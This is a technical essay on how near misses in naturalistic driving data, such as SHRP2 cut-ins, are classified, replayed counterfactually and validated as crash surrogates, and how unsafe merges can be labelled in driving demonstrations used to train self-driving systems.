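Naturalistic driving studies record volunteers' everyday driving and use reviewers to classify events. The American study SHRP2 fitted radar and cameras to the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers. Software flagged events such as hard braking, and expert reviewers then classified them from the video. The database also records who was at fault. *Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025), a study for the self-driving company Nuro, used only SHRP2 near-collisions in which the other driver was at fault, because SHRP2 identifies near-collisions from evasive manoeuvres by the volunteer's own car.

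Near-crashes selected this way will mostly show volunteers compensating for other people's mistakes. They will include few of the volunteers' own mistakes that others compensated for, which are the ones that matter here. If B's driver is the volunteer, the hard braking triggers the software and the merge enters the database. If A's driver is the volunteer, nothing triggers the software, and the merge will be missing unless the driver reports it or an analyst notices it on the video.

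Waymo, another self-driving company, uses surprise to assign roles in a conflict. In *Framework for a Conflict Typology Including Contributing Factors*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues define the initiator as the road user who first does something surprising that another would have to act on to avoid a conflict. An action is surprising if it differs from what a statistical model of ordinary traffic would lead an observer to expect, even if no one present was surprised. The responder is the road user who would need to act, whether or not they do.

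Kusano and colleagues keep these roles separate from legal fault. In their example, a driver brakes suddenly for a child who has run into the street, and a tailgater hits the car from behind. The driver who braked is the initiator, but the tailgater would normally bear all the blame. They also split longer chains into pairs. If A pulls out, B brakes for A, and C brakes for B, B is the responder in the first conflict and the initiator in the second. If both B and C had to respond to A's behaviour, A is the initiator in both conflicts.

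Keeping roles separate from fault is harder when the data are poor. Kusano and colleagues used existing crash codes to apply the typology to American police records of crashes with crossing pedestrians. They counted the driver as the initiator only if the code was "motorist failed to yield", which applied to 26 per cent of the minor crashes and 10 per cent of the fatal ones. That code depends on who had the right of way, so the roles partly depended on legal rules.

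Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye published in 2017, uses a formula. It gives the distance a rear car needs if the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can:

safe distance = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v_f² ÷ 2B

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear driver's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at *a* during that time and then brakes at only *b*, while the front car brakes at *B*. A driver who cuts in and leaves less than this distance is responsible for the danger. If the front car was already in the lane, the rear driver is responsible for keeping the distance. RSS also requires drivers to avoid a crash someone else would cause, if they can do so without causing another.

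With a response time of 0.75 seconds, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 m/s², the safe distance for A's merge is about 75 metres. If B's driver can be relied on to brake at only 4 m/s², it is 117 metres. Merging 30 metres ahead would break the rule under either assumption, although B would need to brake at only about 1.3 m/s². The difference arises because RSS allows for A braking hard after the merge, whereas DRAC assumes that A will hold its speed. The braking rates a developer chooses therefore determine how many ordinary merges count as violations.

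| Convention | What decides the role | A's merge | Car brakes for a child in front of a tailgater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish technique | Who takes evasive action first | B is the relevant road user | The tailgater is, if they brake or swerve |
| Fault coding | A reviewer's judgement | Probably A at fault | Probably the tailgater at fault |
| Waymo's typology | Whose behaviour was surprising | A is the initiator | The braking driver is the initiator |
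| RSS | Who made the distance unsafe | A is responsible | The tailgater is responsible |

For training data, Waymo's convention comes closest to identifying the initiator, because a driver can start a dangerous event without breaking a rule. But it would also identify the driver who braked for the child as the initiator, even though a system should learn to brake in that situation. An analyst therefore needs to know why the initiator acted before treating the action as a bad example.

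### Removing the reaction and running the event again

None of these conventions establishes that there would have been a crash. Counterfactual replay tests that directly, by simulating a recorded event with one party's reaction removed or changed. For A's merge it works as follows:

1. Reconstruct both cars' positions and speeds from the recording.
2. Find the moment when B's driver began to react.
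3. From that moment on, replace B's recorded motion with a constant 30 m/s.
4. Leave A's motion as recorded.
5. Run the simulation until the cars touch, move apart or reach the time limit.

If B had not braked, the cars would have touched 1.5 seconds after the merge at a closing speed of 8 m/s, so B's braking was compensation. The closing speed also shows how bad the crash would have been. *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018) applies this idea to simulated traffic. A driver stops reacting and keeps the current speed for a set time, and the total energy of the resulting crashes measures the risk.

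Olleja and colleagues followed these steps with real near-crashes from SHRP2. A search of the database gave 685 cut-in events, all but three of them near-crashes. An earlier project had reviewed 209 and kept 51, excluding events with slow traffic, distracted drivers, or drivers who steered instead of braking. Olleja and colleagues excluded 13 more, mostly because of poor video. For the remaining 38, an annotator drew boxes around the other car in the video to recover its path. The researchers marked the start of each reaction as the moment the driver's own car first decelerated at 0.2 m/s², and held that car's speed constant from then on.

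Without the reaction, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash. In the other 14, the cars never touched, even though expert reviewers had classed the events as near-crashes. Under the definition of compensation, the drivers in those 14 did not prevent a crash, although some may have prevented a very narrow miss.

Roy-Singh and colleagues found a lower share in 65 SHRP2 near-collisions of many kinds. Only 17 ended in a crash when they removed all braking after the moment the responder could first have noticed the danger. One likely reason for the difference is that the cut-in sample excluded events that looked mild on video. Both results are good evidence that a near-miss label alone does not prove compensation.

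### A scale based on the smallest sufficient reaction

Davis and colleagues put the same idea into a formal causal model. Background conditions, such as speeds and distances, and an evasive action, such as braking at a given strength, together determine whether there is a crash. The severity of an event is the weakest evasive action that would have prevented a crash. A "close encounter" is a crash-free event in which the next weaker action would have led to a crash.

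They applied the model to six cars that stopped one after another on Interstate 94 in Minnesota, using video to estimate how hard each following driver braked and how hard that driver needed to brake. To calculate the chance of a crash, they replaced each driver's braking with the range of braking that other drivers had shown in surprise tests.

| Following car | Braking used | Braking needed | Chance of a crash |
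|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 m/s² | 1.9 m/s² | 0 |
| 3 | 3.8 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² | 0 |
| 4 | 4.3 m/s² | 3.9 m/s² | 0 |
| 5 | 4.9 m/s² | 4.4 m/s² | 0.004 |
| 6 | 5.3 m/s² | 5.2 m/s² | 0.138 |

All five followers braked only slightly harder than they had to, so by that measure all five events were close. But almost all the expected crashes come from the last one, in which the driver had to brake about as hard as B did. Any competent driver could have done what car 2's driver did. The estimates for car 6 are uncertain by about 0.5 m/s², so nobody can be sure how narrowly that driver avoided a crash.

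Each car also had to brake harder than the one in front. Every driver in the middle of the line was both a responder to the car in front and an initiator for the car behind. An analyst who replayed only cars 5 and 6 would attribute all the danger to car 5, whose driver was compensating for car 4.

In the model, braking harder never causes a crash that gentler braking would have avoided. That assumption is reasonable for two cars, but if a third car is following B closely, B's driver could brake hard enough to avoid A and then be rear-ended.

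### How the result depends on the assumed driver

Removing the reaction completely shows whether someone had to do something. It doesn't show how likely an ordinary driver was to do it, and that requires a model of how people react. In A's merge, the latest safe reaction time depends on how hard B brakes:

| B's braking | Latest reaction that avoids a crash |
|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 0.50 s |
| 6 m/s² | 0.83 s |
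| 7.6 m/s² | 0.97 s |

If drivers brake at 6 m/s² and their reaction times are normally distributed with a mean of 0.75 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, about 34 per cent of them would hit A. With a mean of 1 second, 80 per cent would. Both means are plausible for an attentive driver, and A's merge is the same in both cases.

Olleja and colleagues showed the same sensitivity with two models that Regulation 157 offers as examples of a "competent and careful" human driver. One waits until the other car has left the middle of its lane, takes 1.15 seconds to react, and brakes at 7.6 m/s² only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds. It typically braked half a second later than the real drivers and crashed in 3 of the 38 events. The second model predicts where the other car is heading and brakes in proportion to the threat. It typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the real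 drivers and never crashed. An analyst who used the slower model would call those three cut-ins unavoidable, although ordinary volunteers had avoided them.

Bärgman, Boda and Dozza (2017), in *Counterfactual simulations applied to SHRP2 crashes*, also found that the choice of driver model greatly affected their estimates of how much a safety system would help. They considered most parts of such simulations, including vehicles and sensors, relatively mature, but not the models of what drivers do in the last seconds before a crash.

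Roy-Singh and colleagues deal with the uncertainty by simulating a whole range of reactions and adding up the probabilities. An event in which 20 per cent of simulated drivers crash counts as 0.2 of a collision. They tested the method on the 65 near-collisions and 17 actual collisions from SHRP2:

| | Actual crashes | Crashes with no reaction | Expected crashes with modelled reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
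| 17 collisions | 17 | 17 | 12.6 |
| 65 near-collisions | 0 | 17 | 4.6 |
| Total | 17 | 34 | 17.2 |

The predicted total is within 1 per cent of the actual number of crashes, but only because two errors cancelled out. The method predicted too few crashes in one group and some in the other, which had none. The errors should cancel in this way if the drivers in the sample are typical. On 168 dashcam recordings, 131 of them collisions, the method predicted only 79 crashes. Roy-Singh and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to the high proportion of collisions. The method therefore needs a sample with a realistic number of near misses, and its accurate total for SHRP2 is weak evidence that it gets any single event right.

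### Testing each role separately

Developers of self-driving cars also replay events with their own software in place of one of the drivers. According to Roy-Singh and colleagues, Waymo and Baidu have done this with reconstructed accidents, replaying one party's path unchanged while the software drives the other vehicle. The software has to avoid creating the danger if it replaces the initiator, or avoid a danger that someone else created if it replaces the responder.

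Nuro tested its software as the responder in 205 reconstructed scenes. The software crashed in 26, while the human drivers had crashed in 103 and modelled human drivers were expected to crash in about 68. This is good evidence that the software compensates well for others, but a car that does so can still merge the way A did.

To measure the initiator's role, the company re-simulated a quarter of a million miles of recorded driving with a new version of its software. The software started six conflicts that carried some risk of a crash, together amounting to 0.4 expected crashes with injuries and 1.7 with only damage. In one, the car turned right into traffic that had stopped for a school bus, then halted needlessly in the lane. The model estimated that 91.5 per cent of drivers behind would have avoided hitting it. A reward based on outcomes would usually have counted that turn as a success,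 but this score penalises the software for the 8.5 per cent of drivers who would have hit the car.

Other people's help still improves the software's score, because the model assumes that responders are unimpaired and are watching the danger. The score can also exaggerate the risk, because the other cars in the simulation follow their recorded paths and can't adapt when the new software behaves differently from the car that made the recording. Roy-Singh and colleagues accept this because they would rather review a false alarm than miss a fault. They also found that the model overestimated injuries to cyclists, because it didn't allow for a slight swerve that might have been enough.

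### Early and gentle compensation

Measures of sharp reaction miss a cautious driver, B, who prevents a crash by slowing to A's speed over the eight seconds before the merge. DRAC is then zero because the cars' speeds match. The cars are never on a collision course, so time to accident can't be calculated. B brakes mildly, with too little jerk to stand out from ordinary driving.

Studies that select events by sharp reactions leave out such cases. Olleja and colleagues think SHRP2's triggers are more likely to have missed drivers who slowed early than drivers who failed to notice the danger and got away with it. If so, the database under-represents the drivers who respond most carefully. The researchers also had to drop two of their own events, one because the car was already slowing when the recording began and the other because the car never slowed enough to reach their threshold of 0.2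 m/s².

Replay can recover early compensation if it starts early enough. An analyst could take every merge in a recording, whether or not anyone braked hard, go back eight or ten seconds, and hold the speed of the car behind (B) constant from there. But drivers ease off for many reasons, such as a bend, a speed camera or a queue ahead. If B's driver was slowing for an exit, the merging car (A) moved into a gap that would have been there anyway. The positions and speeds would be the same if B's driver had slowed to make room for A, so the analyst would need other evidence, such as where the driver was looking or whether B sped up again after A had merged.

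## How well near misses predict crashes

A replay can show that one merge would have ended in a crash if B's driver had not braked. Engineers usually want to know something broader: whether a road, a driver or a habit with more near misses will also have more crashes. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, set two tests for a surrogate:

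1. It should arise from the same causes as crashes, or similar ones.
2. Its frequency should rise and fall with the frequency of crashes under different conditions.

A measure can correlate with crashes without helping to explain them. Drivers probably honk more often on roads with more crashes, because busy roads have more of both, but counting honks would reveal little about why cars collide.

### Both tests on the 100-car study

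Guo and colleagues applied the tests to the 100-car study of everyday driving, in which reviewers found 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. The reviewers counted any measurable contact as a crash, so most were minor, and the police recorded only 12.

The researchers thought it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to compare causes directly, so they counted contributing factors instead, such as drowsiness or an icy road. Crashes had 2.04 factors on average and near-crashes had 2.14, and no factor appeared only in crashes. This is weak evidence of shared causes, because two events can each have two factors without sharing any.

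Drivers' reactions differed much more: they reacted in 66 per cent of the crashes and 95 per cent of the near-crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, they reacted in 5 of 14 crashes and in all 377 near-crashes. The near-crash figures are high partly because an event counts as a near-crash only if somebody has to take evasive action. Guo and colleagues concluded that the reaction often determines whether an event becomes a crash, but they did not treat it as a risk factor. That choice makes sense for A's merge, since A does the same thing whether or not B's driver reacts in time.

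On the second test, the number of near-crashes accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the number of crashes across types of weather, but only 50 per cent across levels of traffic density. Much of the match across weather may come from exposure, because people do most of their driving in clear weather and would have most of their crashes and near-crashes then anyway.

Near-crashes also helped predict which drivers would crash. In a regression, each additional near-crash multiplied a driver's expected number of crashes by e^0.21, or 1.23. A driver with five more near-crashes than another would therefore have about 2.9 times as many expected crashes.

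Guo and colleagues then checked how pooling crashes and near-crashes affects estimates of how dangerous a factor is. They used the odds ratio, which divides the odds that the factor is present in an event by the odds that it is present in ordinary driving. Suppose drivers look away from the road 10 per cent of the time, so the ordinary odds are 1 to 9. If they were looking away in 30 of 60 crashes, the odds are 1 to 1 and the odds ratio is 9. If they were looking away in 200 of 600 near-crashes, the odds ratio is 4.5. Pooling the events gives 230 out of 660 and an odds ratio of 4.8, which is close to the near-crash ratio because near-crashes are much more numerous.

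In the 100-car data, pooling crashes with near-crashes always lowered the odds ratio but made the estimate more precise. Researchers can therefore use near-crashes to find dangerous habits, as long as they expect to underestimate the danger. The bias would disappear if the ratio of crashes to near-crashes were constant, but that ratio varied with traffic density, road shape and surface condition.

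### Hard braking in California and Virginia

Sixty-nine crashes are too few to support firm conclusions. In *From Lagging to Leading*, Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026) used about 1.7 million police-reported crashes, from ten years of records on roughly 166,000 road segments in California and Virginia. They compared the crashes with hard braking by cars navigating with Google's Android Auto, measured as braking events per unit of distance driven. Most of the authors, though not Guo, work at Google.

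Road segments with at least one hard-braking event were 18 times as common as segments with a reported crash. The braking data came from September 2025 alone, while the crash data were monthly figures from several years. The comparison shows how much more of the road network braking data can cover, but it is not evidence that braking predicts crashes.

For that, the researchers used a regression in which the expected number of crashes on a segment is

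traffic × length × years × exp(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a feature of the segment, such as its braking rate, its number of lanes or whether it contains a ramp, and each β is that feature's weight. The model is a negative binomial regression, a standard choice when crash counts vary more from place to place than chance alone would produce.

The weight on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the braking rate multiplies the expected number of crashes by 2^0.23 in Virginia and 2^0.02 in California:

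| | Virginia | California |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on log braking rate | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Braking rate doubles | 17% more crashes | 1% more crashes |
| Braking rate is 70 times higher | 2.7 times as many crashes | 9% more crashes |

Both weights differ from zero by more than chance would explain, and Li and colleagues call hard braking a reliable proxy for crash risk. But with so many segments, a regression can detect a very small effect, as it does in California. At the merge between Highways 101 and 880, the 70-fold rate of hard braking would on its own raise the model's prediction by only 9 per cent, while having a ramp multiplies the prediction by about 3.5. The two effects overlap, because ramps cause braking and the weight on braking reflects only what the other features leave unexplained. Even so, knowing where the ramps are would be more useful to an engineer in California than the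 braking data.

The researchers attribute the difference between the states to local traffic, roads and driving habits. They also sorted segments into ten equal groups by braking rate and found that the groups' average crash rates generally rose with braking rate. Crash rates vary within each group, so the averages don't show how well braking predicts crashes on any one segment. Because the researchers compared recent braking with crashes from earlier years, the link can reflect only things that change slowly, such as road layout. *Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk* (2026) also supports using braking data as an early sign of raised risk, to complement crash records.

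None of this identifies what caused the braking. B's braking at the merge adds one to the count for that stretch of motorway. That count is enough for an engineer deciding which junction to rebuild, but a developer judging A's merge would also need to know whether B's driver was making up for A's mistake, following too closely or stopping for a queue.

### Knipling's case against near misses

Knipling, in *Naturalistic Driving Events*, argues that recordings of near misses are probably invalid as evidence about serious crashes. Among police-recorded crashes of large trucks in the United States, the 11 per cent that killed or definitely injured someone caused 80 to 90 per cent of the known harm. Studies of everyday driving capture almost no serious crashes. One truck study collected 2,197 "safety-critical events", a category that includes near-crashes and milder incidents, and only four involved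 any contact.

The way researchers collect these events adds to the problem. Anyone can verify a crash from its consequences, but an event enters a near-miss dataset by meeting a trigger that researchers chose, such as braking beyond a certain rate. If they loosen the trigger for drifting out of a lane, the dataset includes more drifts, and the apparent causes of danger change even though driving has not. A team studying tired truck drivers added 1,118 unintended lane departures to 1,075 other events to capture more fatigue. But an earlier study had found that drivers were busy with something else in 77.5 per cent of lane departures, so many of the added events may reflect distraction rather than fatigue.

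Knipling compared 915 safety-critical events involving trucks with a national sample of truck crashes that caused death or injury:

| | Safety-critical events | Serious crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver took no evasive action | 1.5% | 43.8% |
| Truck hit, or would have hit, the vehicle ahead | 43.1% | 12.3% |
| Oncoming vehicle crossed into the truck's path | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| Truck driver was at fault | 80.9% | 55.3% |

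The truck drivers in the last row were usually at fault themselves, often because they were about to run into the vehicle ahead. So when hard braking triggers a recording, an analyst can't assume that the driver who braked was compensating for another driver's error.

Event counts can badly misrepresent the risk of fatigue. The driver had fallen asleep in only one of the 915 events (0.1 per cent), compared with 3.8 per cent of the serious crashes. A sleeping driver doesn't brake or swerve, so nothing triggers the recorder until the truck hits something. In another study, safety-critical events were 1.9 times as likely when drivers seemed less tired, so someone who used these events to measure the risk of fatigue would conclude that tiredness makes driving safer.

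Knipling also reanalysed the 100-car data. Crashes and near-crashes matched almost perfectly in weather, but much less closely in the events that set them off. The correlation between them was only 0.18 across 54 kinds of triggering event, such as an object in the road, and 0.44 across broader types of conflict, such as a conflict with the vehicle ahead. About 54 per cent of the crashes involved a single vehicle, counting those that hit an object or a parked car, compared with 8 per cent of the near-crashes.

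Knipling also objects to leaving drivers' reactions out of the causes. Falling asleep, failing to notice a danger and oversteering are all absent or faulty reactions, and together they made up 65 per cent of the known driver errors in the truck-crash sample. For training data, whether this objection matters depends on which driver the system will imitate. A failure to react is a serious fault in B's driver, and near-crash records contain few examples of it, but it has no bearing on whether A should have merged.

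Knipling's critique cites the 0.21 from Guo and colleagues' regression as a modest correlation, but it is a regression coefficient, and it means that each near-crash multiplies expected crashes by 1.23. Knipling also accepts that near misses can help predict an individual driver's crashes, especially minor ones. He accepts too that researchers can compare a specific kind of event with a narrowly defined kind of crash, such as hard braking with forward collisions in traffic.

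Evidence on individual drivers is mixed, however. In Safe-D's *Behavior Based Predictive Safety Analytics Pilot Study*, drivers' scores for sensation seeking and traffic violations correlated at about 0.2 with near-crashes but only 0.02 to 0.1 with crashes. Chance would produce some of this gap, because few drivers crash during a study and rare events are harder to predict.

### Different crashes, different causes

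In a later paper, *The Heterogeneity Principle*, Knipling and af Wåhlberg trace the opposing view to H. W. Heinrich, an industrial safety engineer who wrote in 1941 that accidents without injury usually had the same main causes as accidents with major injuries. Knipling and af Wåhlberg want researchers to start by assuming that causes differ between kinds of crash and between levels of severity, and to demand evidence before generalising.

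They divided the main causes of crashes into nine categories, such as falling asleep, not looking properly and driving too fast, and correlated the causes of single-vehicle and multi-vehicle crashes in two large American investigations. The correlation was −0.35 in one and −0.15 in the other, so causes that were common in one kind of crash tended to be uncommon in the other. When they compared the same kind of crash between the two investigations, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.75.

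These correlations depend on how finely the researchers divide the causes. Knipling's earlier paper reports a correlation of +0.18 for the truck investigation, using 34 categories instead of nine. Both figures are low enough to support the argument, but the negative sign of the nine-category correlation means little.

Driver drowsiness and crash type also vary with severity. By one American estimate, 3 per cent of drivers in crashes without injury were drowsy, compared with 8 per cent in injury crashes and 15 per cent in fatal ones. In SHRP2, rear-end collisions were 54 per cent of the 98 most severe crashes but only 12 per cent of the 597 most minor. Cars left the road in 12 per cent of the severe crashes and 64 per cent of the minor ones.

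This is a strong argument against treating a mixture of near misses as a miniature version of all crashes, but a weaker one against using near misses to study compensation. When a lone driver runs off the road, usually no other driver could have prevented it, so single-vehicle crashes are largely a separate problem. A's merge is best compared with collisions between a merging car and the car behind it. But removing every compensated merge from the training data would do nothing about drivers who fall asleep or take bends too fast.

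As a remedy, Knipling proposes choosing a target group of crashes and weighting the near misses until they resemble it. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023) describes a version of this. The researchers picked near-crashes that resembled a recorded crash and added them as variations of it, adjusting the weights to keep the overall pattern of the crash data the same.

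### Sorting near-crashes by severity

Another response is to separate the near misses that most resemble crashes from the rest. Virginia Tech, where Guo and colleagues worked, has developed a scale for this. McClafferty and Walker (2024) explain in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity* why near-crashes are harder to grade than crashes. There is no damage or injury to assess, people disagree about how dangerous an event looked, and drivers often react more strongly than necessary. The scale has four levels and combines relative speed, time to collision (TTC) and the type of conflict with the rater's judgement. Training and reference sheets made raters agree more often.

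The institute's definition of a near-crash excludes conflicts that result from a planned manoeuvre, unless the conflict was unexpected. An event could count if A's driver cut in without seeing B, but the definition would seem to exclude it if A's driver saw B and cut in anyway, trusting B's driver to brake. A dataset built on this definition could therefore leave out the drivers who most deliberately rely on others.

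In July 2026, the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* applied manual severity ratings to 2,000 near-crashes from SHRP2. The researchers compared these with crashes at four levels of severity and with samples of ordinary driving, to see whether near-crashes at each severity level were more like crashes or ordinary driving. They also used random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, to test how well an event's features predicted its severity.

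They concluded that near-crashes are a valid alternative for studying the risk of moderate and high-severity crashes, but that their validity for extreme crashes needs more study. This claim is narrower than a general link between near misses and crashes, and it leaves open the cases Knipling considers most important. An earlier analysis of SHRP2, from the National Academies Press, also found significant differences between crashes and near-crashes, including in drivers' ages.

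### Extending near misses to the point of collision

The regression in the Google study needs crash records. Extreme value theory does without them. It is a branch of statistics for estimating how often something more extreme than anything in the data will happen, such as a flood higher than any on record. Applied to traffic, it works as follows:

1. Divide the recording into blocks, such as 20-minute periods or single encounters.
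2. Find the lowest TTC in each block and put a minus sign in front of it, so that higher values are more dangerous and zero is a collision.
3. Fit a curve to these values.
4. Use the curve to calculate the probability that a block reaches zero.

The usual curve is the generalised extreme value distribution. The probability that a block's highest negated TTC is no greater than x is

G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

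The location μ sets where the values centre, the scale σ sets how widely they spread, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the tail thins out. A block contains a crash if its value reaches zero, so the probability of a crash is

1 − G(0) = 1 − exp{−[1 − ξμ/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

Suppose the location is −1.6, the scale 0.3 and the shape −0.1. The expression in square brackets is 1 − 0.1 × 1.6 ÷ 0.3 = 0.467. Raised to the tenth power, it gives a crash probability of about 0.0005 per block. The result depends heavily on the shape:

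| Shape ξ | Blocks with a TTC below 1 second | Crash probability per block | Crashes in 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 7.5% | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 10.2% | 0.0005 | 5 |
| −0.05 | 11.4% | 0.002 | 20 |
| 0 | 12.7% | 0.005 | 48 |

An analyst with 100 blocks would expect 10 or 11 to have a TTC below 1 second whether the shape was −0.1 or −0.05. The analyst could hardly distinguish the two shapes from the data, yet −0.05 predicts four times as many crashes as −0.1. With a shape of −0.2, the curve ends at a TTC of 0.1 seconds, so the model gives a crash zero probability.

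A variant keeps every value beyond a threshold instead of one per block and fits a different curve, the generalised Pareto distribution. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies this method to simulated intersections, then scales the result from the hours observed to a whole year.

Both versions assume that crashes lie on the same smooth curve as near misses. This assumption restates Guo and colleagues' first test, and it may not hold for crashes in which the driver never reacts. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* used extreme value statistics to look for selection bias in the 100-car data. It reports a "severe discrepancy" involving near-crashes in which the driver almost hit the vehicle in front. So even a comparison within one type of conflict can go wrong if the near misses are a skewed sample.

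### Checking the extrapolation

Driving simulators allow a direct check, because people can crash in them safely. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (Cavadas, Azevedo and colleagues, 2018) used an experiment in which 100 drivers overtook slower cars on a two-lane road. The drivers completed 1,287 overtakings and had 9 head-on collisions. The researchers left out the collisions and fitted the distribution to the 463 overtakings that ended with an oncoming car less than 1.5 seconds away. Their preferred model included speeds, gaps, the curve of the road and the driver's gender.

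The model's estimated probability of a head-on collision in these close overtakings was 0.0195, and the actual proportion was 9 out of 472, or 0.0191. The match is close, but with only nine collisions the true probability could be from about 0.007 to 0.031. For collisions with the overtaken car, the estimate was 0.0033 and the actual proportion was 0.0041, based on only two collisions. Cavadas and colleagues chose how to prepare the data for this second estimate partly because it gave better predictions, which makes the agreement less surprising.

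Such a check is rarely possible in real traffic. Anis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, used 20-second recordings from the sensors of Waymo's self-driving cars at two sites each in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. They calculated a two-dimensional TTC for each pair of vehicles and treated every conflicting pair as a block, giving 45 to 108 blocks per site. Letting the distribution vary with the vehicles' speed and acceleration improved the fit.

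Waymo had removed exact locations and dates, so the researchers could not compare their estimates with actual crashes. They tested the model on near misses instead, by comparing the number it predicted below various TTC values with the number in the recordings. The totals for all six sites are:

| Lowest TTC | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.9 s | 83 | 76 |
| Below 0.7 s | 49 | 38 |
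| Below 0.5 s | 22 | 15 |
| Below 0.2 s | 5 | 2 |

Anis and colleagues write that the model overestimates the number of severe near misses and underestimates the number of milder ones. Their site-by-site figures show that the underestimates come mainly from one site in Los Angeles, where the model predicted 16.7 events below 0.7 seconds and there were 23. At the other sites, it usually predicted too many events at every level of severity. Across all sites, the predicted total exceeds the observed total by about 10 per cent for events below 0.9 seconds and by about 50 per cent for those below 0.5. There are too few events below 0.2 seconds for a reliable comparison, but the growing excess is worrying because the method is meant to extrapolate to zero.

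The fitted shapes also varied widely. In the simplest version of the model, the shape was about 0.30 in San Francisco and −0.55 in Phoenix. With these shapes and the other fitted values, the formula above gives a crash probability of 3.4 per cent for each conflicting pair in San Francisco and 0.05 per cent in Phoenix. About one crash in every 30 conflicts is far too many for ordinary city traffic, and the probabilities in the two cities are unlikely to differ by a factor of about 70.

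A follow-up by the same group, *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, covers 28 sites along a road in Miami and adds near misses with kerbs and central reservations, which may help predict single-vehicle crashes. For conflicts between vehicles, the model scored 0.89 between junctions and 0.82 at junctions for separating riskier encounters from less risky ones, where 0.5 is guessing. But it defines risk as the chance that TTC falls below a critical value, so these scores measure how well it predicts serious near misses, and its ability to predict crashes remains untested.

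Even a perfect extrapolation would include the help that other drivers gave. When drivers on a road react quickly, TTC values are higher and the estimated crash risk is lower. In terms of the merge's reward formula, extreme value theory estimates p(1 − q), the chance of a crash given how people on that road currently react. A road authority wants that number, but A's decision should be judged by p, the chance of creating a collision course.

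### Ranking roads and labelling actions

A measure can rank roads correctly even if most of the events it counts don't involve the danger it is meant to detect. Suppose drivers brake hard 1,000 times a month on one road and 200 times on another, and one in ten of these events on each road is a response to an unsafe merge. The first road has 100 such merges and the second has 20, so the braking counts rank the roads correctly. But a developer who labelled the action before every hard-braking event as unsafe would be wrong nine times out of ten.

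The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the same problem appears in real data. Of the 65 near-collisions in the Nuro study, 48 ended without a crash even when the researchers removed the responder's braking. Labelling those 48 as cases of compensation would be wrong, no matter how well near-collisions predict crashes across thousands of roads. Such mistakes have little effect on a comparison between roads if they are about equally common on each one, but a system trained on the mislabelled cases learns something false about a particular action from each of them.

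A near miss can be a bad example to copy even though, as Knipling's evidence shows, near misses are a poor sample of serious crashes. If B had to brake to avoid hitting A, A's merge was dangerous, whether such merges cause 1 per cent of deaths or 20 per cent. To establish that, the developer needs evidence about that particular merge, such as a counterfactual replay in which B doesn't brake. Crash statistics can help the developer decide which kinds of near miss to look for first.

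## Finding and using near misses in driving demonstrations

A driving dataset can contain millions of merges, too many for people to review. Developers need an automated screening routine that checks every clip and leaves only the doubtful cases to human reviewers.

### A screening procedure

If the sensors recorded both parties, the routine can work as follows:

1. Reconstruct the trajectory of every road user in the clip, including those behind the recording car, and note when the sensors lost sight of anyone.
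2. For every merge, lane change, turn and crossing, calculate how close the road users would have come if the others had kept their earlier motion. Also calculate how hard the others had to brake after a standard reaction time. Include events in which nobody braked hard.
3. Replay the events that pass a loose threshold, with the responder's reaction removed, and keep those that end in a crash.
4. Decide who was the initiator, who was the responder, and why the initiator acted.
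5. Label the few seconds in which each party acted, and record how certain the label is.

The last step labels actions, because the same clip can contain both good and bad driving. A's merge produces these labels:

| Part of the event | Label |
|---|---|
| A moves into the lane | Unsafe: B had to brake at 5.3 m/s² |
| A drives on at 22 m/s | None |
| B approaches at 30 m/s | None, or unsafe if B was speeding |
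| B brakes | Good recovery |

If A carried only forward-facing sensors, the correct label for the merge is "unknown". Many datasets would treat it as safe by default.

The near miss therefore contains two demonstrations, A's mistake and B's recovery from it. Deleting the clip removes the mistake, but it also removes an example, rare in ordinary driving, of what to do when a car cuts in 12 metres ahead.

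Examples like B's can be very useful. *OnCue* (2026) describes tests in which a driving model has to avoid a road user who emerges from behind an obstruction. The researchers trained one copy of the model on ordinary driving logs and another on an equal mix of logs and demonstrations of successful avoidance. On 484 new tests, the second copy's collision rate was 54.8 percentage points lower, and its share of safe responses was 37.8 per cent, compared with 6.5 per cent for the first. The demonstrations came from an "oracle", not human drivers, but they served the same purpose as B's braking.

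### Four uses of a label

Suppose again that 100 demonstrators faced a 12-metre gap and 5 merged, and that the screening labels all five merges unsafe. A developer using behavioural cloning can change how much those five count in the training sum:

| Treatment of the five merges | Weight | Learned chance of merging |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 1 | 5% |
| Give them less weight | 0.2 | About 1% |
| Remove them | 0 | 0 |
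| Mark them as negative examples | −1 | Driven towards 0 without limit |

Removal works here because the other 95 demonstrators showed an alternative. But at the end of a slip road in dense traffic, where nearly everyone takes a short gap, removing the unsafe merges could leave almost no examples. The system would then have to extrapolate from what drivers did elsewhere.

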